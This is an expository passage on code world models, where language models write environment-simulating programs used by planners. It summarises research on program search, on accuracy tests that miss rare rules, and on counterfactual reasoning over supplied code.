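In a code world model, a language model writes a program that simulates the environment, and a planner uses the program to try out actions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with asking the language model to predict each step itself. People can inspect the program, replay it and check it separately from the model that wrote it. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes one such system, GIF-MCTS, in which a language model edits the program and a search keeps the versions that best explain recorded transitions. In another system, by Lehrach and colleagues, a language model writes the complete rules of a game.

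These systems don't calculate a prior. The programming language and the language model's training determine which programs they consider. A search that keeps only one program gives the others no weight, so the dominance argument doesn't apply. A planner may have to run the simulation thousands of times for each decision, which in practice rules out slow programs, even short ones that describe simple worlds.

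Accurate prediction doesn't ensure good planning either. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) confirms on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four that planning with a written program beats letting the language model choose moves directly. But it also finds that a program can pass an accuracy test on random play and still be inadequate for playing well, and it studies this with rules that seldom come into effect. Suppose a rule matters in one of every 10,000 random moves. A program without the rule is right 99.99% of the time, and a test of 1,000 moves has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A planner that looks for unusual advantages may then choose exactly the moves the program gets wrong. The study is relevant to actions not taken, since a planner must compare many moves it won't make, but it doesn't examine what would have happened after a different move in a particular past game.

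*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) does test that kind of question. It gives a language model code with random variables whose values the model can't see. The model has to go through Pearl's three steps, starting by inferring those values from what happened. This tests reasoning about supplied code, not whether a system would learn the right code from data.

Suppose a system has to learn such code from a record of the bettor's wins and losses. Programs for the one-coin dealer and the two-coin dealer fit any record equally well, so the system's answer about a bet on heads will depend on which program it happened to write.
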